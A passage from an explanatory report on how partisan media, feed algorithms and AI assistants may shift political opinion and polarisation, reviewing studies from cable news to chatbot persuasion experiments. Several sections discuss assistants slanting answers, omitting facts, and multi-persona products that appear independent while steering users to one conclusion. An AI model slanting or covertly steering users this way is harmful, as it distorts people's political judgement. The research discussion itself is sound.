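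Cable television gave viewers an alternative to the news. According to Prior, people who liked politics then watched more news, while those who preferred entertainment watched less and became less likely to vote. The electorate became more partisan without anyone changing their views. Suppose there are 30 strong Democrats, 30 strong Republicans and 40 moderates. If everyone votes, strong partisans make up 60% of voters. If half the moderates stop voting, that share rises to 75%.

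This argument is about the choice between news and entertainment, and it would hold even if every news programme were neutral. It explains why elections might become more polarised, but not why the views of all Democrats and all Republicans, including those who don't vote, would grow further apart. Prior reviewed the research in *Media and Political Polarization* (2013) and found no firm evidence that partisan media were making ordinary Americans more partisan.

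The data on turnout are also mixed. DellaVigna and Kaplan cite Prior's finding that the spread of cable in the 1970s lowered turnout, but they found that the arrival of Fox News raised it. This may be because new entertainment channels draw people away from politics, while a partisan news channel draws some of them in.

Audiences have also separated less than the account might suggest. In 2000, 37.5% of people who had watched Fox in the past week were Republicans and 29.4% were Democrats. In a smaller sample from five metropolitan areas, 54% of people who had watched at least one half-hour block of Fox were Republicans and 16% were Democrats. Only the casual audience was mixed, so the degree of separation depends on whether one counts viewers or hours. One piece of evidence that does point towards cable is Martin and Yurukoglu's observation that polarisation has grown most among older people,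 who also watch more cable news.

### Readers discount what they expect

A reader who knows an outlet's politics can allow for them. Suppose a left-leaning newspaper endorses the Democrat 95% of the time when the Democrat is the better candidate and 85% of the time when the Republican is. A reader who starts at 50% should become only 53% confident that the Democrat is better after the paper endorses the Democrat, because it would probably have made that endorsement anyway. If it endorses the Republican, the reader should become 75% confident that the Republican is better.

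Voters seem to take a newspaper's known politics into account, at least roughly, when they judge its endorsements. Chiang and Knight (2011), in *Media Bias and Influence*, found that unexpected endorsements raised support for the endorsed candidate, while endorsements that fit a paper's known politics had less influence. This may help explain why *The Sun*'s move to Labour had such a large effect, since its readers had known it for years as a Conservative paper.

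But people don't fully discount for a source's slant. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that Fox's effect did not shrink between 2000 and 2004, even though viewers had time to learn its slant. Readers of *The Sun* almost certainly knew it was hostile to the EU, yet the boycott suggests that it influenced them over many years.

### What carries over to an assistant

In Martin and Yurukoglu's model, television polarises because viewers sort themselves among channels. American users of AI assistants have sorted themselves much less so far, since about nine in ten use ChatGPT and similar shares of each party get political information from chatbots. An assistant that takes a side with that audience resembles the slanted channel in the simulation where people had no preference for like-minded news. That channel shifted the opinion of the public as a whole but left it in one cluster. If Democrats and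 Republicans chose different assistants, assistants would be much more like cable television.

A single popular source also concentrates influence. In the same model, one owner of all three cable channels in 2008 could have swung the presidential vote by almost 29 points by changing their slant, compared with 19 points for CNN acting alone. This is a worst case because it assumes the owner cares only about votes, not about losing viewers, but opinion could still shift a lot without the gap growing.

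Slant is harder to discount when it comes from an assistant. Fox and *The Sun* have political reputations, which their critics constantly repeat. An assistant answers in a neutral tone and may lean on one question but not on another, so its users may not know what to correct for. People on both sides might therefore accept more of a slanted answer from an assistant than from a partisan channel. Once an assistant has a political reputation, some users will discount its answers, though the evidence on Fox suggests that a reputation alone would not end the assistant's influence.

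The Fox viewers in Broockman and Kalla's experiment watched 14 hours a week, and *The Sun* campaigned against the EU for decades, while someone might ask an assistant only a few political questions in a month. The estimate of 0.3 points for 2.5 minutes a week is an average over people who watched no extra Fox and people who may have watched a great deal, and their viewing continued for years, so it doesn't show that brief exposure is enough. It also can't be scaled in proportion to viewing time, because at 14 hours a week it would imply a shift of about 100 percentage points.

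Finally, a news channel chooses its subjects, whereas an assistant usually answers the question the user asks. This makes it harder for an assistant to keep a topic off the agenda, since a Fox viewer could ask it about a story the channel hadn't covered. An assistant can still leave facts out of its answer, which is coverage filtering on a smaller scale. People who ask about politics may also be harder to persuade than the sports fans who came across *The Sun*'s editorials, because they are more likely to have firm views already. People who search for something else and read a politically slanted AI summary at the top of the page are more like those sports fans.

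## Evidence from social media feeds and recommendation algorithms

On Facebook, X (formerly Twitter) and YouTube, a recommendation algorithm, or recommender, chooses much of what each person sees, whereas television viewers choose their own channels. The recommender usually ranks posts by predicted engagement. It uses the person's past behaviour to estimate how likely they are to click on, like, share or keep watching each post, then combines these estimates into a score and shows the highest-scoring posts first. If a platform counts one share as five likes, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a share scores 0.30, so it appears above a post with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a share, which scores 0.25.

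Ranking changes which posts people see as well as their order. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, compared X's algorithmic feed with a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often in the algorithmic feed, and posts from political activists 27% more often.

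In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the activist Eli Pariser warned of the harm personalisation could do. According to the filter-bubble hypothesis, recommenders learn what each person likes and show them more of what they already agree with, and this one-sided exposure drives opposing groups further apart. The "rabbit hole" hypothesis adds that the recommendations become more extreme over time.

### How one-sided feeds are

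Feeds favour like-minded content, though few people see only that. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, analysed what American adults saw on Facebook in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4% of that content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and 14.7% from those on the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources. Posts about politics made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw.

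Ranking explains some of this imbalance, but not most of it, according to research cited in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). People also tend to befriend and follow others who share their politics. In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2021) separated the two causes by getting people to subscribe to news outlets on Facebook. Even after they subscribed, Facebook's algorithm showed them fewer posts from outlets that opposed their politics than from outlets that shared them. In a controlled experiment reported in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), engagement-based ranking and personalisation together made what people consumed more polarised and extreme.

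### Making feeds more or less one-sided

To study whether one-sided feeds also change what people think, academics and researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran three experiments during the 2020 US presidential election. Each changed people's feeds for three months. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one on both platforms (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*). Another team removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds, recruiting from 193,880 users who had agreed to take part. Nyhan and colleagues moved posts from like-minded sources down the feeds of Facebook users in an experiment with 23,377 participants.

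The table shows the share of Facebook content that came from each kind of source. It combines figures from Nyhan and colleagues and from Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. The remaining content came from sources on neither side.

| Feed | Like-minded sources | Opposing sources |
|---|---|---|
| Usual algorithm | 53.7% | 20.7% |
| Chronological order | 48.1% | 18.7% |
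| No reshared posts | 51.1% | 19.7% |
| Fewer like-minded sources | 36.2% | 27.9% |

None of the three experiments detectably changed polarisation in feelings towards the parties or in views on issues. Removing reshares did reduce political knowledge, according to an independent observer of the project quoted in Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023).

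Switching users to a chronological feed and removing reshared posts were weak tests of the filter-bubble hypothesis, because they hardly changed the balance between like-minded and opposing sources. Nyhan and colleagues changed that balance considerably by moving like-minded posts down the feed. They could rule out effects larger than 0.12 SD on all eight of their main measures, and their sample was large enough to detect a change in affective polarisation of just 0.019 SD among participants. But politics was a small part of the feed to begin with, and the like-minded posts were replaced more by posts from politically neutral sources than by posts from opposing ones.

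Liu and colleagues instead tested the hypothesis by making recommendations more one-sided. They built a website that resembled YouTube, with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, viewers chose the next from four recommendations. Some viewers saw two from each side of the issue, while others saw three that took the same side as the video they had just watched. The researchers ran three experiments of this kind and a fourth on rabbit holes, with 8,883 participants in total.

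Viewers with slanted recommendations watched more one-sided videos, but their opinions barely changed. Most of the estimated effects on opinion were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions, on a scale from 0 to 1, were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among some moderates, and both appeared in only one of the three experiments. In the rabbit-hole experiment, videos that became steadily more extreme had no more effect than videos that stayed at the same level.

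The researchers also chose the first video each moderate saw. When the later recommendations were slanted, moderates who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one.

### Hearing from the other side

Hearing from the other side may increase polarisation rather than reduce it. The usual citation for this is *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018), by the sociologist Chris Bail and colleagues. They paid Twitter users to follow an automated account that reposted messages from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other side. After a month, Republicans in this group had become more conservative in their policy views, an example of backlash. Democrats moved slightly to the left, but the shift was not statistically significant.

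Levy's experiment also exposed people to opposing political views, but produced no backlash. In February and March 2018, he recruited 37,494 Facebook users and randomly offered them subscriptions to up to four liberal outlets, up to four conservative outlets or none. About half of those offered subscriptions accepted at least one, without being paid to. Two months later, 17,635 people completed a second survey.

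Affective polarisation was 0.03 SD lower among people offered outlets from the opposing side than among people offered like-minded ones (the intent-to-treat effect). For people who subscribed because of the offer, Levy estimates an effect of 0.06 SD, and the gap between their ratings of the two parties on the feeling thermometer narrowed by about 1 degree. The outlets' slant had no detectable effect on political opinions.

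Bail's and Levy's results conflict only in part. On policy views, Bail and colleagues found backlash, while Levy found no detectable change. Levy's finding of improvement concerned feelings, not policy views. Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues (2023), in *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media*, also note that Levy used messages from news outlets instead of opinion leaders. People may react worse to a politician from the other party than to a news story from a paper they wouldn't normally read.

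The Facebook experiment with fewer like-minded sources raised the share of posts from opposing sources by about 7 percentage points, and Nyhan and colleagues found no backlash there either. The evidence therefore shows that backlash can happen on social media, but not that it is the normal response to opposing views.

### Hostile posts

The tone of a feed can also affect polarisation. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that changed how many hostile political posts people saw on X. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party and support for political violence. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and they made up about 11% of the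 average feed.

Piccardi and colleagues ran a ten-day experiment with 1,256 participants in the summer of 2024. They left everyone's feed alone for the first three days. For the next seven, they moved hostile posts down the feed for some people and added hostile posts for others. Compared with a control group, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, with margins of error of about 2 degrees, but they point in opposite directions, as they should if hostile posts are the cause. The researchers found no sign that Democrats and Republicans responded differently.

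In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested whether less divisive feeds have similar effects over a longer period. They recruited 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit and gave most of them one of five alternative rankings for up to six months around the 2024 election. On average, the new rankings lowered affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. The thermometer gap narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt less warmly towards their own party.

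Estimated polarisation was lower under all five rankings, but only two of the reductions were statistically significant on their own. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted insults and outrage reduced polarisation by 0.042 SD, and the one that added news from a politically varied set of reliable outlets reduced it by 0.044 SD. The rankings had no significant effect on empathy with the other side or on support for partisan violence.

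According to Stray and colleagues, the thermometer gap in the United States has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over four decades, so 1.5 degrees equals two and a half years of growth reversed. The effect on a whole platform could be larger, because the researchers could change feeds only on desktop computers. People who post for a living might also become less hostile if hostility stopped winning them an audience, which the experiment could not test.

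The new rankings also reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day but increased it on X by 0.32 minutes, so making a feed less divisive doesn't always reduce the time people spend on it.

### Switching an algorithm on and off

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. About three-quarters of them had been using the algorithmic feed, which is the default.

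People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right on an index of questions about policy and current events. For example, 25% of them thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who switched the algorithm off did not detectably change their views. Affective polarisation didn't change in either group.

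Republicans and independents seem to account for the whole shift to the right, while Democrats' views hardly moved. If so, the algorithm widened the gap between the parties' views (attitude polarisation), even though their feelings about each other stayed the same. The sample was too small to test reliably whether the groups differed.

The accounts people follow may explain why switching the algorithm on had more effect than switching it off. People who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. By the end, those chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. Someone who turns the algorithm off after years of use still follows the accounts it led them to. The difference may also arise because people who had deliberately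 chosen the chronological feed respond differently from people who kept the default.

This could help explain why the chronological feed had no detectable effect on polarisation in the 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiment. It might also explain why deactivating an account, which also removes the followed accounts, sometimes has political effects. According to Gauthier and colleagues, an experiment in 2018 found that leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation. A larger one, described by Iyer, involved 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, some of whom deactivated their accounts for six weeks before the 2020 election. Those who left supported Trump less, but the difference did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Deactivation removes friends, advertising and news along with the ranking, so these experiments can't show which of them matters.

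### Why the verdicts differ

Some of the disagreement between studies arises because they measured different things. Changing how much hostility people saw affected their feelings about the other party, while a feed that promoted conservative posts affected their opinions on current issues. Moving posts from like-minded sources down the feed affected neither, perhaps because the change applied equally to non-political posts, such as holiday photographs.

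The treatments also vary in length, from an average of 23 minutes in the YouTube experiments to six months in Stray and colleagues' study. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from months or years of viewing. But longer treatments have not produced clearly larger effects. Showing people fewer hostile posts for seven days and giving them less divisive rankings for up to six months each changed thermometer scores by about 2 degrees or less. However, the first study measured only warmth towards the other party, while the second measured the gap in warmth between the two parties.

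Most of these experiments reduced something that might polarise people, partly because increasing it would be harder to justify ethically. Nyhan and colleagues point out that adding like-minded content might do more harm than removing it does good. Piccardi and colleagues' results are consistent with a similar asymmetry for hostile posts: a 91% cut in exposure warmed feelings by 2.1 degrees, while a 23% increase cooled them by 2.5. These estimates are too imprecise to establish whether the asymmetry is real.

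The 2020 chronological-feed experiment is also disputed, because Meta changed the control group's feed while the experiment was running. Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's algorithm to limit false claims of voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment.

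Guess and colleagues reported that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall and applied throughout the experiment, Facebook's ordinary algorithm would have shown only about 22% less than the chronological feed. According to Courthouse News, the project's independent observer told the editor of *Science* that the researchers had not widely discussed the changes. Meta said it had been open about them.

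The criticism is mainly about misinformation, but it could also apply to the polarisation result. If the emergency changes made the algorithmic feed less divisive than usual, the chronological feed had less room to improve on it. The changes are less likely to explain Nyhan and colleagues' result, because both groups in that experiment used the algorithmic feed. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect from switching off the algorithm on another platform, in a year without a presidential election, so the emergency changes are probably not the only reason for the null result on Facebook.

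### Why an assistant is different

A recommender selects from posts by many people and favours those that hold attention, whereas an assistant writes a single answer to a question. Several of the findings therefore cannot safely be applied to assistants.

An assistant that takes a side could still increase polarisation, even though changing the mix of sources on Facebook had no effect. Politics was about 7% of the median user's feed, but someone who asks an assistant about immigration gets an answer that is entirely about immigration. Viewers in the YouTube experiment could also pick a recommended video from the other side. The first video, which the researchers chose, is more like an assistant's answer, and it did move moderates slightly. However, it was made by a human advocate, and viewers saw it without having asked a question.

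The results on hostile posts don't transfer well to assistants either. They show what happens when people see more or fewer attacks on the other party, but an assistant can favour one side without attacking anybody. Some people therefore expect chatbots to moderate opinion where social media inflames it, but removing hostile posts from a feed doesn't test that. The backlash on Twitter also doesn't show how people would respond to an assistant, because the Republicans in that experiment were reading messages from prominent liberals. An assistant doesn't belong to a party, though some users may come to see it as partisan.

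X's algorithm promoted conservative content to both sides, as an assistant with a conservative lean would. The conservative share of political posts rose from 5.4% to 9.3% in Democrats' feeds and from 52.4% to 54.2% in those of Republicans and independents. But Democrats still saw few conservative posts, which may be why their opinions hardly changed. They would encounter much more of a conservative lean from a shared assistant that didn't adapt its answers to its users' views.

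The lasting effect of X's algorithm may not carry over to AI assistants, since it seems to depend on the accounts people follow, and an assistant's users build up no such list. An assistant's influence would have to last in some other way, such as through what people remember of its answers. But the difference between switching on and switching off still matters for designing experiments. If people who had used an assistant for years gave it up for a month and their opinions stayed the same, that would not show that the assistant had never influenced them.

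## Persuasion by one source and by many

When people turn from a feed to a single assistant, one source replaces many. This may change how persuasive each person finds a message. It also changes whether the slants and mistakes of different sources offset each other across the public.

### Several speakers, or one speaker several times

In *Effects of Source Magnification of Cognitive Effort on Attitudes* (1981), the psychologists Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty had students watch recordings of people arguing for a compulsory final-year exam. Three speakers who each gave a different argument were more persuasive than one speaker who gave all three. Three speakers who all gave the same argument had no such advantage.

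Harkins and Petty attributed the advantage of several speakers over one to the fresh attention listeners pay whenever a new person starts to speak. Closer attention makes good arguments more persuasive but bad ones less so, and with weak arguments, several speakers were less persuasive than one. The speakers also had to seem independent. In *Information Utility and the Multiple Source Effect* (1987), their advantage disappeared when students heard that they had prepared their arguments together as a committee.

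An assistant that gives five arguments for higher immigration is a single source. If these results apply to assistants, its good arguments persuade less than they would coming from five people, and users are less likely to notice when its arguments are bad.

However, a single source can seem like several by repeating itself. Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007), in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, asked 177 students how many New Jersey homeowners supported preserving open space, an issue the researchers had invented. Students who read one supportive statement by one homeowner estimated 57%. The estimate was 66% when the same homeowner made three such statements, and 72% when three homeowners made one each. Repetition raised the estimate about 60% as much as adding two more homeowners did. The pattern was the same among the 137 students who correctly remembered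 how many homeowners had made the statements, so it did not depend on confusion about who had said what.

These students were estimating what other people think, so the experiment bears more on perceived polarisation than on attitude polarisation. An assistant that keeps presenting one side's view might make that view seem more common than it is. The effect could be weaker than in the experiment, though, because an assistant, unlike the homeowner, does not belong to the group whose opinion people are estimating.

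Repetition also affects what people believe. *Repetition, not number of sources, increases both susceptibility to misinformation and confidence* (Foster, Huthwaite and colleagues, 2012) found that repeating a false claim about an event misled people more, while attributing it to more eyewitnesses did not. In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Yousif, Aboody and Keil gave people several news articles supporting a claim, such as that a tax policy would help the economy. Readers were as confident in the claim when every article cited the same expert as when each cited a different one.

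That last result is disputed. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists one attempt to repeat the study in *The Illusion of Consensus*, which failed. *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) reviews other experiments in which people gave independent experts slightly more weight. In one, only 23% of participants consistently did so. In another, independent experts were more persuasive only when the researchers strongly emphasised their independence.

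Connor Desai and colleagues' own two experiments suggest why the results vary. They showed 278 people invented social media posts about genetically modified crops. Everyone saw one post on each side, followed by nine more that all took the same side. For some participants, each of those nine posts cited a different expert, and for others they all cited the same one. Confidence rose by a similar amount in both groups over the first three one-sided posts, then kept rising among people who saw new experts and levelled off among those who saw the same one. Many earlier experiments had stopped at three or four sources, before the difference could appear.

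If an assistant persuades people like a single expert repeating the same view, its influence on a given question should level off after a few conversations. Several assistants that agree could keep adding to each other's influence, because users may treat them as independent sources even if they run on the same model.

### Rival messages

Much political persuasion works by framing, or presenting an issue in terms of one consideration instead of another. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested how people respond to opposing frames. One topic was a proposal to limit urban growth. In pretests, people had found two arguments strong, the preservation of open space (for) and the economic costs (against), and two others weak.

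People who read a single strong frame moved towards it. People who read strong frames from both sides ended up close to those who had read neither. When people read a strong frame and an opposing weak one, they moved towards the strong one, even if the weak one appeared twice. The weak frame sometimes pushed them further towards the strong frame's side. Opposing frames cancelled each other out only when they were about equally convincing.

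In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman separated rival messages by days or weeks. Many people gave more weight to the latest message because the effect of the earlier one had faded, but those who had formed a firm opinion on first reading tended to keep it. Someone who asks one assistant about immigration in March and its rival in May may therefore reach a different opinion than if they had compared the answers side by side.

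Party cues can also prevent opposing messages from cancelling each other out. In *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) told some participants that the parties were far apart on an issue. These participants followed their own party's position whichever side had the stronger argument. If users came to see one assistant as Democratic and another as Republican, each might persuade only its own party's supporters.

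Even when opposing messages cancel each other out, the parties may not move closer together. In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004), Sniderman and Theriault found that people who heard a single frame often moved towards it whatever their values, while people who heard both sides were more likely to choose the position that fitted their values. Hearing both sides makes people less likely to be swayed by one frame, but it may also restore a disagreement that a one-sided message had narrowed.

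### Adding up the pushes

If an assistant moves each of its users one point to the right on a 100-point opinion scale, and 40% of voters use it, average opinion among voters moves right by 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 points. If two rival assistants each reach a different 20% of voters and move their users one point in opposite directions, the average moves by 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.

That zero does not show the large difference between rivals with mixed audiences and rivals with partisan ones. The table assumes two parties of equal size, with 40% of each party's voters using an assistant. It also assumes that the push is the same for every user, whereas in the earlier gap formula it depended on how far the user's view was from the assistant's.

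| Assistants | Left party | Right party | All voters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One assistant pushes everyone right | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Two equal rivals, both with mixed audiences | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unequal rivals with mixed audiences: 30% pushed right, 10% left | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Two equal rivals, each pushing its own party outwards | −0.4 | +0.4 | 0 | +0.8 |

Competition between assistants with opposing slants therefore limits shifts in the public's average opinion, but it limits changes in the gap between the parties only if each assistant has users from both. Competition also helps much less when one assistant is far more popular than the others. If 36% of voters used one assistant and 4% used an equally persuasive rival with the opposite slant, the average would still move by 0.32 points.

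### Errors in common

Several sources can also correct each other's mistakes, but only if they make different ones. Take a yes-or-no factual question and five sources that are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right when three, four or all five of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

If five independent sources are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 84% of the time. Five products that all repeat the answer of one underlying model are right 70% of the time, the same as a single product. If the five give a shared answer on half of all questions and err independently on the rest, their majority is right about 77% of the time. Independence helps only when each source is right more often than not. If five independent sources are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only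 about 32% of the time.

Unanimous agreement is even easier to misread. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, an answer is right nearly 99% of the time when five independent sources agree on it, but only 70% of the time when the five are copies of one model. A user who mistakes the copies for independent sources will be far too confident in their answer.

People who read the same sources and reason correctly from their assumptions can still polarise if they disagree about which sources are independent. Suppose three assistants say that a policy works and three newspapers say that it doesn't, and each is right 70% of the time. One reader thinks that the assistants reached their answers separately but the newspapers all copied one report. This reader counts three opinions against one and, starting from 50%, becomes 84% confident that the policy works. Another reader, who also starts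 from 50% but thinks that the newspapers are independent and the assistants all repeated one source, ends up at 16%.

Similar arithmetic applies to the many slants that are matters of emphasis or values, where no answer is correct. Suppose five assistants each reach 8% of voters, and each is equally likely to push its users one point left or one point right. If the five leans are independent, the typical shift in average opinion is about 0.18 points (0.08 × √5). If all five assistants inherit the lean of one model, the shift is always 0.4 points.

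Real language models are not fully independent of each other. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* cites research on more than 350 models, which found that they give the same wrong answer far more often than chance would produce, and that the most accurate models do so most. Switching to a better assistant may therefore do little to correct the errors that the best models share.

In the same paper, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues report an experiment, with no human participants, on what happens when copies of one small open model talk to each other. They created groups of 25 agents and gave each agent a role, such as nurse or retiree, and an initial position on abortion, climate policy, immigration or whether politics should move left. In each group, twelve agents started on each side and one started neutral. Over ten rounds, the agents read each other's arguments and wrote new ones. In a control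 condition, the same agents saw only their own earlier text.

In 98 of 108 discussions, the agents' final positions were less varied than when the same agents worked alone. They did not generally settle on a compromise. In 53 discussions, every agent that still held a position was on the same side, and on average the positions had become more extreme. A person who consulted such a group after its discussion might see 25 endorsements of one view, even though the group had started evenly divided.

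### When competition exposes slant

Competition between media companies could leave the public better informed or give each audience the slant it prefers. Economists have worked out conditions under which each would occur.

Mullainathan and Shleifer's *The Market for News* (2005) assumes that readers enjoy having their beliefs confirmed and that newspapers can slant a story by choosing what to emphasise. When unemployment rises slightly, for example, one newspaper can quote an economist who fears a recession and another can quote one who expects a recovery, while both report the figure correctly. If all readers share a belief, competing newspapers all slant towards it, and competition lowers prices without improving accuracy. If readers disagree, newspapers divide the market and slant towards opposite extremes, because the more they differ, the less they need to compete on price. Someone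 who read both could piece together a balanced account, but a reader who wants confirmation has no reason to buy the second newspaper.

News outlets may slant their reports even when readers want only the truth. Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006) showed that an outlet that wants a reputation for accuracy has a reason to say what its audience expects, because rational people trust a source less when it contradicts their beliefs. This incentive weakens if the truth comes out soon afterwards, or if an independently owned rival might expose the error. Competition should therefore reduce slant more for claims about who won an election than for claims about how immigration will affect wages in twenty years.

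In *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), the same economists tested which pressures matter in practice. They measured how closely the language of American newspapers resembled that of Republican or Democratic members of Congress. Readers' politics explained about a fifth of the variation between papers and the owner's identity far less, which suggests that slant came more from customers' preferences than from owners'.

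Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, analysed rivals who choose what evidence to produce for an audience that sees all of it. Competition is certain to reveal at least as much as collusion only if each rival can, on its own, add any evidence the others leave out. Suppose one assistant describes what immigrants pay in taxes and omits the pressure on housing. A rival arguing for the opposite conclusion will supply the missing facts if it has access to them. If only one company has the relevant data, competition may reveal less than collusion would.

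Competition can expose an assistant's slant only if some users want accuracy more than confirmation and see rival assistants' answers. A correction by Gemini doesn't help a person who asks only ChatGPT, unless a journalist or a friend passes it on. The assistants must also draw on different evidence and make different errors, which separate ownership alone doesn't guarantee.

Unlike a newspaper, an assistant can also give each reader different content. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, it takes at least two papers to give opposing audiences the slants they like. A single assistant could serve both audiences by accommodating each user's politics.

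### Assistants with several voices

If a single voice is the problem, a company could build several voices into one product. In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) propose assistants that show several "personas" at once. In their mock-up, a Skeptic, an Optimist, a Fact Checker and a Philosopher answer the same question in parallel, and users can change how many personas there are and how much they differ. They argue that a polished answer from one authoritative voice leaves the user with nothing to compare, while several competing answers make it obvious that the question is contested.

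The paper by Ghosh and colleagues reviews other research and has no data on how people use a product that shows several perspectives. Some of the research it cites is also weaker support than it first appears. In an experiment by Song and colleagues, several AI agents changed people's opinions on topics such as self-driving cars more than a single agent did, particularly among younger and less educated participants. Ghosh and colleagues treat this as support for showing several perspectives, but they also describe the agents as a homogeneous group that moved people toward its own position. A group's greater persuasiveness is an advantage only if the group does not push everyone the same way.

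The main objection is that many AI voices controlled by one company only appear independent. The company chooses the personas, writes their instructions and usually runs them all on one model. Users may see four named characters who reach the same conclusion as four separate opinions, and the experiments on repeated experts suggest that many people would not discount this agreement enough. Ghosh and colleagues accept that a product that appears to offer many views but steers users towards one conclusion would manipulate them in a more sophisticated way than a single voice would. Telling users that the personas share a model might help, just as it helped to tell students that three speakers were a committee, but it would also remove much of the reason to consult more than one.

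How serious the objection is depends on what the personas are for. If users are meant to treat agreement between personas as evidence that a factual claim is true, the objection is decisive, because five personas with the same errors are no more reliable than one. If the aim is to show the range of views on a question of values, the personas needn't be independent. One writer can describe both sides of the abortion debate fairly, and one model could too, as long as each side would recognise its own best arguments in the description.

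A single model may fail to keep the views distinct. In the control condition of *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, agents lost 44% of the variety in their positions without reading anyone else's arguments, and nearly all of that loss came the first time they rewrote their own. Three sets of instructions designed to preserve disagreement in group discussions mostly delayed the loss by about one round. These were small models, and larger ones may hold an assigned view better. But the results support showing separate first answers side by side rather than the outcome of a debate between personas.

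Ghosh and colleagues, however, cite a creativity experiment in which agents that discussed a problem produced more original ideas than one agent that played all the roles. The two findings are compatible, because a discussion can produce a new idea and still leave all the agents in agreement on it. For political questions, where the purpose is to show users a range of positions, the loss of disagreement matters more.

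Separate models are more independent than personas. Ghosh and colleagues describe modular pluralism, a system that combines a main model with smaller ones trained on text from politically or culturally different communities. The main model summarises their answers, selects one or combines their probabilities. The smaller models contribute different material, but whoever controls the main model still strongly influences what users read.

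Ghosh and colleagues warn that users who can choose the personas may invite only the disagreement they find comfortable. Republicans could then keep the conservative persona and Democrats the progressive one, which would recreate the partisan audiences in the table's last row within a single product. A fixed panel of personas avoids this but lets the company decide which views to include.

A fair panel that everyone saw would probably reduce the assistant's power to move the public in one direction. The panel's effect on polarisation is less certain. It gives the two parties no single position to move towards, so it may not narrow the gap between them as a shared assistant would. If people respond as they did in Sniderman and Theriault's research, Democrats and Republicans would each take the arguments that suit their values and stay about as far apart as before.

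## Experiments in which a slanted chatbot moves opinion

Since 2024, researchers have run many experiments in which people talk to a chatbot that takes a side and then report their views. In the largest, researchers told the chatbot to argue for a side, though a few experiments test something closer to an ordinary lean. Most report how far participants moved on average, but not all give the separate figures for each group needed to calculate the gap between them.

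### Chatbots told to persuade

The largest tests so far are the three experiments in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, which involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes to a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and then rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

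On average, the chatbots moved people 9.4 points towards the position they argued for. OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people about 9 points in conversation, but only 6.1 points when they read a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of the conversations with GPT-4o remained, or 3 to 4 points.

Larger models were more persuasive, but later training mattered more than size. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Giving a model information about the user, such as their initial view and reasons for it, added less than half a point.

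The most effective instruction was to use facts and evidence, which shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when researchers told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Instructions to tell stories or appeal to the user's moral values were less effective. Across the eight strategies the researchers tested, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with an additional shift of about 0.3 points.

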